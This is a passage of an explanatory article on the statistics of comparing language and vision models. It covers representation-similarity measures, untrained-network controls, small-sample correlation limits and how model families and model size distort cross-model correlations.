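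Widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so the baseline varied a great deal. When two layers differ in width, the Gaussian baseline is the geometric mean of the baselines for the two widths. Compared with a vision model 1,024 wide, an unrelated language model would score 0.50 if it were also 1,024 wide and 0.67 if it were 8,192 wide. Larger language models would therefore have seemed more similar to vision models even if the two had learned nothing in common.

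The researchers then correlated each measure's scores with the ranking of the language models by how well they predict text:

| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA, one vision family only | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| CKA with the width bias removed by formula | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, one vision family only | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
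| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On this evidence they proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods.

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, most of them with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. The dispute is only about whether similarity rises with capability.

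### Twelve language models behind 204 pairs

These correlations are computed over 204 model pairs, which combine 12 language models with 17 vision models. The ranking of language models therefore has only 12 distinct values, each repeated 17 times. A claim about what happens as language models improve has at most 12 independent data points behind it, and fewer if models from the same family resemble each other.

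A fall to 0.45 over 12 models does not support the statement by Gröger and colleagues that calibrated CKA "shows no systematic increase with model size." If 0.45 were a correlation over 12 independent models, it would be compatible with true values from about −0.17 to 0.81, a range that includes both no trend and a strong one. Treating the 204 pairs as independent would give a range of 0.33 to 0.55, which excludes zero and would suggest that a moderate trend had survived.

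The 0.45 correlation probably also understates the remaining trend. Scores vary between vision models in ways that a ranking of language models can't explain, and this variation lowers a correlation over pairs. Averaging each language model's 17 scores first would remove this variation, and the correlation over the 12 averages would be at least 0.45.

The other rows of the table make the remaining trend look less certain. Restricting linear CKA to one vision family, with the same 12 language models, lowers the result from 0.45 to 0.31. The version of CKA with the width bias removed by formula ends at −0.01, although this correction agreed closely with the researchers' own in their simulations. There is good evidence that width and layer selection inflated the original trend, because the before and after figures come from the same models and there is a known reason for the difference. But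 the remaining trend could be anything from nothing to a fairly strong relation.

The correlation for neighbour overlap is more robust. It barely changes under calibration, and a value near 0.85 would be clearly above zero even over 12 independent models. But shuffling inputs removes only chance similarity, not the effects of other differences between weak and strong language models, such as size and training data, that could also affect neighbour overlap.

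Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with video models in place of image models and found the same pattern. This is useful evidence about vision models, but it adds little about language models because they compared the video models with the same language model families.

### Shared neighbours or shared distances?

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected to the word "local". Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap uses only nearby inputs, and it records which inputs are neighbours but ignores how far apart they are. Comparing the two measures therefore can't show which difference matters.

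To separate them, You and colleagues built a measure that ignores distances but covers the whole set of inputs. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For unrelated models it averages 2/*n*, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs (1,023 links per tree), so width doesn't inflate it.

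All 204 pairings of the same 12 language models and 17 vision models also scored significantly above chance on this measure, using the same calibration, and scores generally rose with model size. Tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You and colleagues conclude that models also converge in their global structure, if the comparison ignores distances.

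That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. The link from an input to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, and at most two inputs can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links join an input to its nearest neighbour. Tree overlap therefore largely measures neighbour overlap, and a very high correlation between the two is unsurprising. The researchers themselves caution that the links need not be long and that the tree does not capture the full global geometry.

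Their experiment on distances is more informative. They kept the shared neighbours and shared links but gave each one less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length, and they made this penalty stricter in steps. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts the weight to about 0.39, the calibrated scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. This drop alone proves little, because a stricter penalty has to lower the scores. The penalty also changed which models scored highest, which it did not have to do. For neighbour overlap, the average Spearman correlation between model size and score within a language model family fell from 0.91 with no penalty to 0.74 with the mildest and 0.29 with the strictest.

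You and colleagues tested this decline using individual language models as the unit, which is right because the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models. These models come from three families with five, three and four members. They shuffled the size labels within each family in all 17,280 possible ways, applying each new labelling to all the vision models at once, and counted how often the decline from the mildest to the strictest penalty was as large as the real one. The p-value was 0.016 for neighbours and 0.015 for trees. The test covers only the weakening of the trend, not whether the trend without a penalty exceeds chance.

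Gröger's group had found something similar with a version of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close inputs. Raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were about zero. Both groups therefore found that the models are much more similar in which inputs they group together than in how far apart they place them. But both studies used the same 12 language models and the same kind of Wikipedia data, so the second is more a reanalysis than a replication.

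### Untrained networks as a control

A baseline made by shuffling the inputs leaves out the similarity that comes from the inputs. Two sentences that share most of their words start out close together, and a network with random weights will tend to keep them close. Two untrained language models that process the same sentences would therefore probably score higher on similarity than shuffled data.

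*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an untrained network produces findings. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis of the time, without correcting for the number of voxels (small volumes of the scan) tested, and found voxels that significantly predicted the emotions in the photographs.

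In the equivalent experiment, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. In several layers, some of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training data better than chance.

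These two results probably have different causes. Testing many directions in many layers will produce some significant correlations by luck, as happened with the salmon. The probe's success on new sentences is harder to explain by luck. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a classifier can learn which activations go with "wonderful" and which with "dreadful". The activations do contain this information, but it comes from the text rather than from training the network.

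As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and checking how often they do as well as the trained one. They tried this with 20 random copies of BERT. On the sentiment task, probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. For predicting parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were significantly better, and the apparent effects were much smaller than in a comparison with guessing.

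With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained model has to beat every copy to reach significance. The sentiment result shows that the usual comparison with guessing was far too easy to pass, but it is weak evidence that training added nothing, especially as the gap grew in the later layers.

A researcher can also randomise only part of a network. In an experiment on a small Pythia model, researchers kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, and randomised the later layers. They then used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. The embeddings alone already contained some of this information, but by the final layers the trained model did significantly better than the partly random copies. This supports the claim that the layers after the embeddings learned to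 add to that information, which is narrower than the claim that the model represents space.

The same idea applies to similarity scores. A researcher who has compared trained models A and B can compare random copies of A and B on the same inputs, with the same measure and the same search over layers. Each control answers a different question:

| Control | What it keeps | What a higher score rules out | What it leaves open |
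|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Trained models, layer widths, search over layers | Chance similarity due to width or selection | Similarity inherited from the inputs |
| Random weights | Inputs, architecture, tokenizer | Similarity that untrained networks of this design already have | What training taught the models, and whether they use it |
| Trained embeddings, random later layers | Inputs, architecture, word-level knowledge | Similarity due to the embeddings alone | Whether the later layers compute in the same way |

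Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". Two models trained on similar text will learn many of the same facts about words, so their representations will be more alike than those of random networks even if they process those facts by different steps. More ambitious methods than probes and similarity scores also need a random-network control. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in random transformers, and a proof that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed on random networks.

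The random-weight control matters more when comparing two language models than when comparing a vision model with a language model. Two language models that read the same 1,000 prompts receive the same words, word order and prompt lengths, which could make their representations similar before either has learned anything. An image and its caption share almost no surface features, so there is little in the inputs to make an untrained vision model and an untrained language model look similar, and shuffling may be nearly sufficient for the 204 vision-language pairs.

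## How much can a correlation across five, ten or twenty models show?

The correlation of 0.45 that remained after Gröger's group calibrated CKA came from 12 language models, too few to distinguish between no trend and a strong one. Researchers can work out such limits before collecting data, because they depend mostly on the number of models. The figures here are for the best case, with independent models and a single test planned in advance. Related models, differences in size and repeated testing weaken the evidence further.

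### The smallest correlation that can be significant

Unrelated properties rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a small sample. If the number of previous-token heads had nothing to do with copying accuracy, their correlation across five models would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Across 21 models the standard deviation would be 0.22. The usual test allows for this by converting *r* into a *t* statistic, where *n* is the number of models:

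*t* = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With eight models and no association, *t* lies more than 2.45 from zero only 5% of the time. A *t* of 2.45 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.71, so a correlation must be at least that strong, in either direction, to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The hypothetical correlation from earlier, 0.70 over eight models, falls just short.

| Models | Smallest significant *r* | 95% interval if the observed *r* is 0.8 |
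|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.81 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 21 | 0.43 | 0.56 to 0.92 |

Perugini, Gambarota and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values*, call this threshold the critical effect size. They suggest reporting it when nobody planned the sample size in advance. This advice suits studies that use whatever models are available. The threshold also helps readers interpret negative results, since across eight models even a correlation of 0.7 would not be significant.

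The intervals in the table come from a formula called the Fisher transformation. Sample correlations can't exceed 1, so when the true correlation is high they bunch up below 1 and spread out further in the other direction. The transformation stretches the scale to remove most of this asymmetry:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

On the new scale, the standard error is roughly 1/√(*n* − 3), whatever the true correlation. For *r* = 0.8, *z* is 1.099. With six models, the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.577, so the 95% interval is 1.099 ± 1.13 (1.96 × 0.577), or −0.03 to 2.23. This converts back to correlations of −0.03 to 0.98. The approximation is rough with so few models, and it assumes that neither property has extreme values.

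The same *r* of 0.8 is therefore compatible with no relation if it comes from six models. With 12 models, no relation is no longer plausible, but the true correlation could still be 0.42 or 0.94. One property would account for about 18% of the variance in the other at 0.42, and about 88% at 0.94. Adding more models narrows the interval slowly, because its width on the Fisher scale is inversely proportional to the square root of *n* − 3. Halving the width for 21 models would take 75.

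*At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (Schönbrodt and Perugini, 2013) gives an example from a psychology questionnaire, in which the correlation between two scales was recalculated as each person was added. After 20 people it was 0.69, with a p-value below 0.001. After all 274, it had fallen to 0.26. The 95% confidence interval after 20 people would have been 0.36 to 0.87, which excludes the final value. This should happen only occasionally, and some other correlations in the same data hardly moved, so the example is probably more dramatic than most. But a researcher who stopped at 20 people could not have known whether this correlation was one of the stable ones.

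They also ran simulations to find the sample size after which a correlation stays close to its true value. Their widely quoted answer of about 250 is for the weak correlations typical of personality research, and strong correlations settle sooner. When the true correlation was 0.7, it took 65 data points before 80% of the simulated studies stayed within 0.1 of it as more data were added. According to nicebread's *corEvol*, the repository that holds the corrected code, a misplaced parenthesis made the program measure this margin in plain correlation units and not on the Fisher scale, as the paper described. The 65 is therefore for staying between 0.6 and 0.8. It is about three times the largest sample in the table.

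### How often would a small study detect a real correlation?

If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of six models will find a significant correlation about 16% of the time. With ten models the figure is 31%, and reaching the conventional target of 80% takes about 29 models. These percentages also come from the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation of 0.5 to a *z* of 0.549. With ten models the standard error is 0.378, so the observed *z* must exceed 1.96 × 0.378 = 0.741 to be significant, which happens about 31% of the time.

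The number of models needed depends heavily on the true correlation. Reaching 80% power takes about 7 models if the true correlation is 0.9, 14 if it is 0.7 and, according to Schönbrodt and Perugini, 46 if it is 0.4. A small sample can therefore be enough when the relation is very strong. A correlation of 0.9 would be extraordinary in most of psychology, but it is less so among language models, where many properties rise with size. *Power-up*, a reanalysis of statistical power in neuroscience, similarly found that some studies had far more participants than they needed because the effect was larger than the researchers expected.

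Measurement noise reduces power further by pulling correlations towards zero. Suppose the true correlation between head count and copying accuracy is 0.7, but repeated measurements of the same models correlate at only 0.8 for each property. Even with unlimited models, the observed correlation would then be 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.56. The power of a ten-model study would fall from about 63% to 39%. Extra prompts do help with this problem, because they make each model's data point more accurate and so recover some of the lost power.

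### Why significant results from few models are too large

With eight models, no correlation below 0.71 can be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive result overstates it by at least 0.21. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens even when researchers are careful and honest, because they consider a result only if it passes a threshold higher than the true correlation.

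*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of the problem. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the proportion of significant estimates with the wrong sign. *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results* (Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè, 2022) applies both to Pearson's *r*. The procedure is to assume a true correlation, imagine repeating the study many times, keep only the significant results, and average their absolute values.

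For a true correlation of 0.5, the approximate results are:

| Models | Power | Average significant *r* | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 23% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 38% | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 64% | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 29 | 80% | 0.54 | 1.1 |

The pattern agrees with Gelman and Carlin's more general finding that exaggeration becomes a problem once power drops below 50%, while at 80% power significant results overstate the true effect by a factor of only about 1.12. The exaggeration is worse for weaker correlations. If the true correlation is 0.3, the average significant result from eight models is about 0.79, more than two and a half times the true value, and about one significant result in thirty has the wrong sign. If the true correlation is 0.1, about one in four has the wrong sign.

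A reader who sees only the significant results will therefore find that the smallest studies report the strongest correlations. With five models, any significant correlation is at least 0.88, whether the true value is 0.9 or 0.2. A significant result from five or six models therefore does not show that the effect is very strong. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls the belief that it does the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy, a name it takes from Loken and Gelman.

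Whether a sample counts as small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin's main example was a study of 2,972 participants, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Most known influences on the sex ratio are around 1 percentage point or less. Even if the true difference were 1 percentage point, which Gelman and Carlin thought too generous, a significant result from this study would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

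Bertoldo and colleagues open with a case closer in size to a cross-model study. Researchers scanned the brains of 13 people while they were being left out of a virtual ball game, and reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain region and self-reported distress. A later critique included the study among many whose correlations seemed implausibly high. The usual 95% interval for *r* = 0.88 and *n* = 13 is 0.64 to 0.96, but the 95% holds only if the researchers would have reported any correlation they found. If they would have reported only a significant one, both the estimate and the interval are too high.

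Small samples can greatly exaggerate the effects that reach significance. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* drew small samples from a larger collection of brainwave recordings. At a sample size of 30, average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had effect sizes more than five times those in the full data. The paper measured effect size as a proportion of variance, which behaves like the square of a correlation, so a fivefold inflation corresponds to a correlation about 2.2 times too large. That is still a serious error, and many cross-model comparisons use fewer than 30 models.

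A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out, it makes the estimates that pass more exaggerated. With eight models, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the smallest significant correlation from 0.71 to 0.83. Reporting results regardless of significance removes the exaggeration. A single eight-model correlation is still very imprecise, but if researchers report every one, the average is close to the true correlation.

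Statisticians disagree about whether exaggeration ratios belong in routine use. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens, Altoè and several others, argues that critical effect sizes and estimates corrected for selection work better. Altoè had also co-written the tutorial on applying the ratios to correlations. In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) criticized Gelman for calling the two errors rhetorical and saying that he wouldn't typically use them himself. Gelman replied that he does recommend them to others, but seldom needs them because he seldom selects results by significance.

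For cross-model correlations, the critical value is probably more useful than the exaggeration ratio because it requires only the number of models. The ratio also requires a reasonable guess at the true correlation, based on evidence from outside the study, and little such evidence exists for most properties of language models. The ratio is still a good way to explain why a replication with more models will usually find a weaker correlation.

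### A single unusual model

The calculations so far assume that no single model dominates the result, but in a small sample one model easily can. Suppose a researcher measures two properties in five small models and gets the pairs (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5). The correlation between the two properties is 0. The researcher then adds one much larger model, which scores (10, 10). The correlation across all six models is now 0.98, with a p-value of about 0.0004 and a 95% interval from 0.85 to nearly 1.

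Pearson's *r* is calculated correctly here, but it depends on the product of each model's distances from the two averages, and the sixth model is so far from both that its product outweighs all the others. Statisticians call this a high-leverage point. The six models show only that the two properties have no relation among the small models and that the large model is higher on both. The second finding compares one large model with a group of small ones, and a p-value of 0.0004 greatly overstates the strength of that evidence.

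The simplest check is to recalculate the correlation with each model left out in turn. Here it drops from 0.98 to 0 without the large model. In the earlier example of head counts and copying accuracy, where *r* was 0.70, leaving out one model gives values between 0.62 and 0.80. This correlation is much more stable, but leaving out one model can still change the conclusion. Without model F, which had six previous-token heads but copied rather badly, the correlation over the remaining seven models is 0.80 and the p-value falls from 0.054 to 0.03. A researcher who found some reason to exclude F, such as an unusual tokenizer, could then report a significant result. It is therefore best to report the whole range and to decide on exclusions before seeing the correlation.

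Rank correlation is the standard way to reduce the influence of extreme values. For the six pairs, Spearman's coefficient is 0.45, which is far from significant. It is above 0 because the large model still ranks first on both properties.

Ranks contain less information than the original values, and a very small sample has few possible orderings. An exact rank test considers every order in which the second property could have ranked the models. Four models have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. One matches the first property's order exactly and one reverses it, so even a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, and the test can never reach significance at the 0.05 level with four models.

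Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, so a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.017. If one neighbouring pair is out of order, the p-value rises to 0.083. With six models, the smallest significant coefficient is 0.89 for Spearman's and 0.81 for Pearson's. With eight, it is 0.74 and 0.71, so the gap between the two thresholds becomes small fairly quickly as models are added.

Ranks also give small differences the same weight as large ones. If two models score 54% and 55% on copying, another thousand prompts might reverse their order, and Spearman's coefficient would change as much as if they had been ten points apart. Reporting both coefficients takes little effort, and a large gap between them is a good reason to look at the plot.

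### Measuring evidence with likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio directly measures how much better one hypothesis predicts an observed correlation than another does. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, with probability densities used for a continuous quantity like *r*. A ratio of 10 means the result was ten times as probable under the first hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 means the result doesn't favor either. A small p-value doesn't show whether the researcher's preferred explanation predicts the correlation any better than the alternatives do.

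Even if we know only that a result was significant, we can roughly estimate how strongly it favours a given correlation over no association by dividing the test's power by its false-positive rate. For six models and a true correlation of 0.5, this ratio is 16% / 5%, or about 3 to 1. For 29 models it is 80% / 5%, or 16 to 1, so a result with p < 0.05 is about five times as much evidence in the larger study.

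Using the observed value of *r* gives a more precise answer. Suppose another eight models produce a correlation of 0.75 between head count and copying accuracy, with a p-value of 0.03. The researcher compares three explanations. The first is that previous-token heads do the copying in all the models, which the researcher expects to produce a true correlation of 0.7. The second is that larger models have more of these heads and copy better for unrelated reasons, which would produce a true correlation of 0.6. The third is that head count and copying accuracy are not associated.

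On the Fisher scale, the observed correlation is 0.973 and the standard error for eight models is 0.447. A hypothesis that predicts a value *d* standard errors from the observed one has a relative likelihood of exp(−*d*²/2), which is 1 for a perfect prediction.

| Explanation | Predicted correlation | On the Fisher scale | Standard errors from 0.973 | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared copying mechanism | 0.7 | 0.867 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
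| Effect of size | 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| No association | 0 | 0 | 2.18 | 0.09 |

The result favours the shared mechanism over no association by about 10 to 1, but over the effect of model size by only about 1.2 to 1. A paper that reported only the p-value would have tested the mechanism only against no association, which few people found plausible to begin with.

To get the odds after seeing the result, a reader has to multiply the 10 to 1 likelihood ratio by the odds they gave beforehand. If they thought the shared mechanism four times less likely than no association, the new odds are 10 to 4 in its favor, or a probability of about 71% if these were the only two possibilities. The ratio is also close to the highest this result can give, since no predicted correlation, including 0.75, gives more than about 11 to 1 against no association.

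Most researchers don't predict a particular correlation. If they predict only that it is positive, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the ratio averages over good and bad predictions and falls to about 5.5 to 1. The claim that models share a mechanism doesn't imply a particular correlation until someone specifies how strongly the mechanism affects the behaviour and how much it varies between models. Different specifications give different ratios, so this is a weakness of the method as well as of the research.

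### When more models don't help

It would be natural to respond by testing more models. Whether this works depends on how different the predictions are. On the Fisher scale, the predictions of the shared mechanism and of no association are 0.867 apart, while those of the mechanism and of the size effect are only 0.174 apart. If the true correlation is 0.7, the typical (median) likelihood ratio is exp[(*n* − 3) × gap² / 2], which gives:

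| Models | Shared mechanism over no association | Shared mechanism over effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 12 | 30 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 21 | 870 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 50 | tens of millions to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 155 | practically unlimited | 10 to 1 |

Going from 8 to 21 models turns weak evidence against the null hypothesis into overwhelming evidence, but barely helps distinguish between the two candidate explanations. With 21 models, the result would still favour the wrong explanation about 36% of the time. It would take about 155 independent models to reach a typical likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in favour of the correct one. If both explanations predicted a correlation of exactly 0.7, the ratio would be 1 for any number of models.

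A very small p-value can therefore mislead readers of a larger study. It establishes that the two properties vary together, but a reader who considers only the proposed explanation and the null hypothesis will think it establishes the explanation too.

It is better to find a comparison for which the explanations predict different correlations. If the eight models were all the same size, the size effect would predict a correlation of about 0. If the mechanism still predicted 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.75 would favour the mechanism over the size effect by about 10 to 1. It would typically take 155 models of mixed sizes to provide that much evidence.

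## How do model families and model size distort a cross-model correlation?

The calculations so far treated each model as an independent draw, but the models in real samples are seldom close to independent. A researcher who needs 20 open language models will usually take several sizes from each family, such as Qwen or Llama, because developers release models in sets. Developers also often make a new model by training an old one further, so some models in a family start from another's weights.

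Anthropologists ran into the same problem in 1889, when Francis Galton noted that societies can't serve as independent cases in cross-cultural comparisons because they share histories of invention and exchange. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) traces what is now called Galton's problem through anthropology, linguistics and biology. The standard statement for biology is *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985), which calls species from one evolutionary tree "manifestly nonindependent" and warns that ordinary tests overstate the significance of correlations across them.

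Suppose a researcher measures ten models from each of two families. Models in the first family have about three previous-token heads and copy with about 55% accuracy, while those in the second have about seven heads and 65% accuracy. Within each family, head count and accuracy are unrelated. The correlation over all 20 models will still be high and its p-value tiny, but the only evidence behind it is a single difference between two families. Any two properties that differ clearly between the families would correlate just as strongly, either positively or negatively.

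Pooling groups can also hide a relation that holds within them. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, found both errors in a data set of 9,000 examples from 15 African languages. The study tested whether statistics of a model's representations can identify which examples would benefit from a larger model. Pooling the languages inflated the correlation for one statistic nearly fivefold and masked it for another.

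### Tracing a model's relatives from its outputs

Shared origins matter partly because they leave traces in the finished models. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) showed that these traces are enough to reconstruct family relationships from short pieces of output, without access to the models' weights or training records.

Their method adapts a formula from population genetics. They took 128 fragments of mathematical text, each cut off partway through a line, and had each model continue each fragment 32 times. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, to reduce the effect of differences between tokenizers. Two models score as similar if they tend to continue the fragments in the same way. A standard algorithm then turns the distances between all pairs of models into a tree.

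The reconstructed tree matched the true one for five Mistral 7B descendants whose developers had disclosed how they made them. When the algorithm used fragments of computer code instead, it put the root in the wrong place but got the branching right. Yax and colleagues then applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, all of which are now old. Most Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models fell into clear clusters.

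OPT, Pythia and Falcon models, from three different developers, were more mixed. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a version of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. A researcher who picks one model from each developer may therefore still have a sample of related models.

Two unrelated models of similar ability will also continue many fragments similarly, so similar outputs don't prove common descent. The Mistral test is better evidence because the models' true family tree was known.

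### How many independent models are there in a sample of 21?

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the related ones at hand. For *n* models in families of equal size it is

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC]

Here *m* is the number of models per family. ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike family members are on the property being studied. It is 0 if two members of one family are no more alike than two models from different families, and 1 if all members of a family have the same value. The denominator is the variance multiplier used earlier for prompts grouped by model, applied here to models grouped by family.

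For 21 models in five families, *m* averages 4.2. If the ICC is 0.8, the effective sample size is 21 / (1 + 3.2 × 0.8), or about 6. A correlation across six independent models has to reach 0.81 to be significant, compared with 0.43 for 21.

Adding more models from the same families hardly helps. With an ICC of 0.8, an unlimited number of models from these five families would count as only 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 independent models. Adding a sixth family of about four models would bring the total to about 7 independent models.

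The formula was derived for averages. For a correlation between two properties, it should use the product of their ICCs. If both ICCs are 0.8, the product is 0.64, and the 21 models count as about 7 independent ones instead of 6. Relatedness reduces the effective sample size much less when models in the same family are similar in only one of the two properties.

### Holding model size fixed

As mentioned earlier, size alone can make two properties correlate, and this happens even among unrelated models. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how two properties would correlate among models of the same size. The researcher predicts each property from size with a straight line, keeps the prediction errors, and correlates the two sets of errors. For properties X and Y and size S, this is equivalent to

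partial *r* = [*r*(X,Y) − *r*(X,S) × *r*(Y,S)] / √{[1 − *r*(X,S)²] × [1 − *r*(Y,S)²]}

In the previous section, head count and copying accuracy correlated at 0.75 across eight invented models. Suppose model size correlates at 0.85 with both head count and accuracy. Size alone would then produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72 between them. The partial correlation, controlling for size, is (0.75 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.10, so nearly all of the original correlation could be due to size.

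This estimate is unreliable with so few models. If size correlated with both properties at 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.31. Each control variable also reduces the effective sample size by about one, so the standard error on the Fisher scale is 1/√(8 − 1 − 3) = 0.5, and the 95% interval for the original estimate runs from −0.71 to 0.79. Eight models are therefore too few to tell whether any relation remains after controlling for size.

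The calculation also removes only the effects that the chosen measure of size captures. Researchers normally use the number of parameters (weights), which is an imperfect guide to ability. Ogunade compared models with about 278 million and 560 million parameters on the 15 African languages. The smaller one answered 54.5% of the questions correctly and the larger one 52.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

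### Twenty-one multilingual models from five families

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) handles both problems more carefully than most cross-model studies. It examines whether models that represent different languages similarly are better at transferring skills between languages.

They used five models each from BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3 and OPT, and one from SmolLM3, ranging from 125 million to 14 billion parameters. OPT learned mostly from English text and served as a baseline. The researchers ran every model on the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages and measured how much its representations had in common across languages. They did this in four ways:

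- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) measures how thoroughly languages mix among nearest neighbours. For each token, the researchers found the five other tokens with the most similar representations and recorded which other languages appeared among them.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) compares each neuron's activity on a sentence with the same neuron's activity on the translation. The neurons need no matching because both sentences go through one model.
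- GMM dominance fits a statistical distribution to each language's representations and counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.
- CKA, the dot-product measure described earlier, compares the representations of sentences with those of their translations.

To measure transfer, they trained each model further on English examples of a task and tested it in up to nine other languages. They did this for reading comprehension, logical inference, commonsense reasoning, topic classification and question answering, then averaged the five results into one transfer score per model. All the correlations are Spearman's:

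| Measure | Correlation with transfer | With size held fixed | *p* when shuffling within families | Correlation without OPT (16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 | 0.78 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

Like You and colleagues, the researchers shuffled the transfer scores only within families. They did this 10,000 times, recalculating the correlation over all 21 models each time. Every shuffle preserves the differences between families, so a correlation that comes entirely from those differences will stay about as high. This happened with ANC, where about 40% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as high as the real one. For ILO, only 1.4% did.

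Leaving out OPT also weakened the correlations for ILO and ANC. The five OPT models score low on both measures and on transfer, so they widen the range, as a single unusual model did in the earlier example. ILO's correlation remained the strongest of the four. ILO was also the only measure to pass all the checks, including a test on each task, corrected for multiple comparisons. Holmström and colleagues recommend it as the primary measure.

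They also found a plausible reason why GMM dominance performed poorly. It first keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variance, which left just two directions in every model with a high score. A probe could identify a token's language no better than chance from those two, but with 96 to 99% accuracy from the discarded directions, which therefore held the information the measure was supposed to assess. GMM dominance gave the XGLM model with 4.5 billion parameters a score of only 0.03, as low as OPT's, although that XGLM model transferred well. This explanation is convincing because it doesn't depend on the correlations across 21 models.

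Holmström and colleagues acknowledge that related models make the sample smaller than it looks, with an effective between-family size "closer to five". The individual scores in their appendix support this, giving an ICC of about 0.85 for ILO and 0.84 for transfer, slightly above the 0.8 assumed earlier. A correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.96 with 21 independent models, but 0.33 to 0.99 with six.

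The family averages give a similar picture:

| Family | Models | Average ILO | Average transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 5 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| BLOOM | 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| XGLM | 5 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| SmolLM3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

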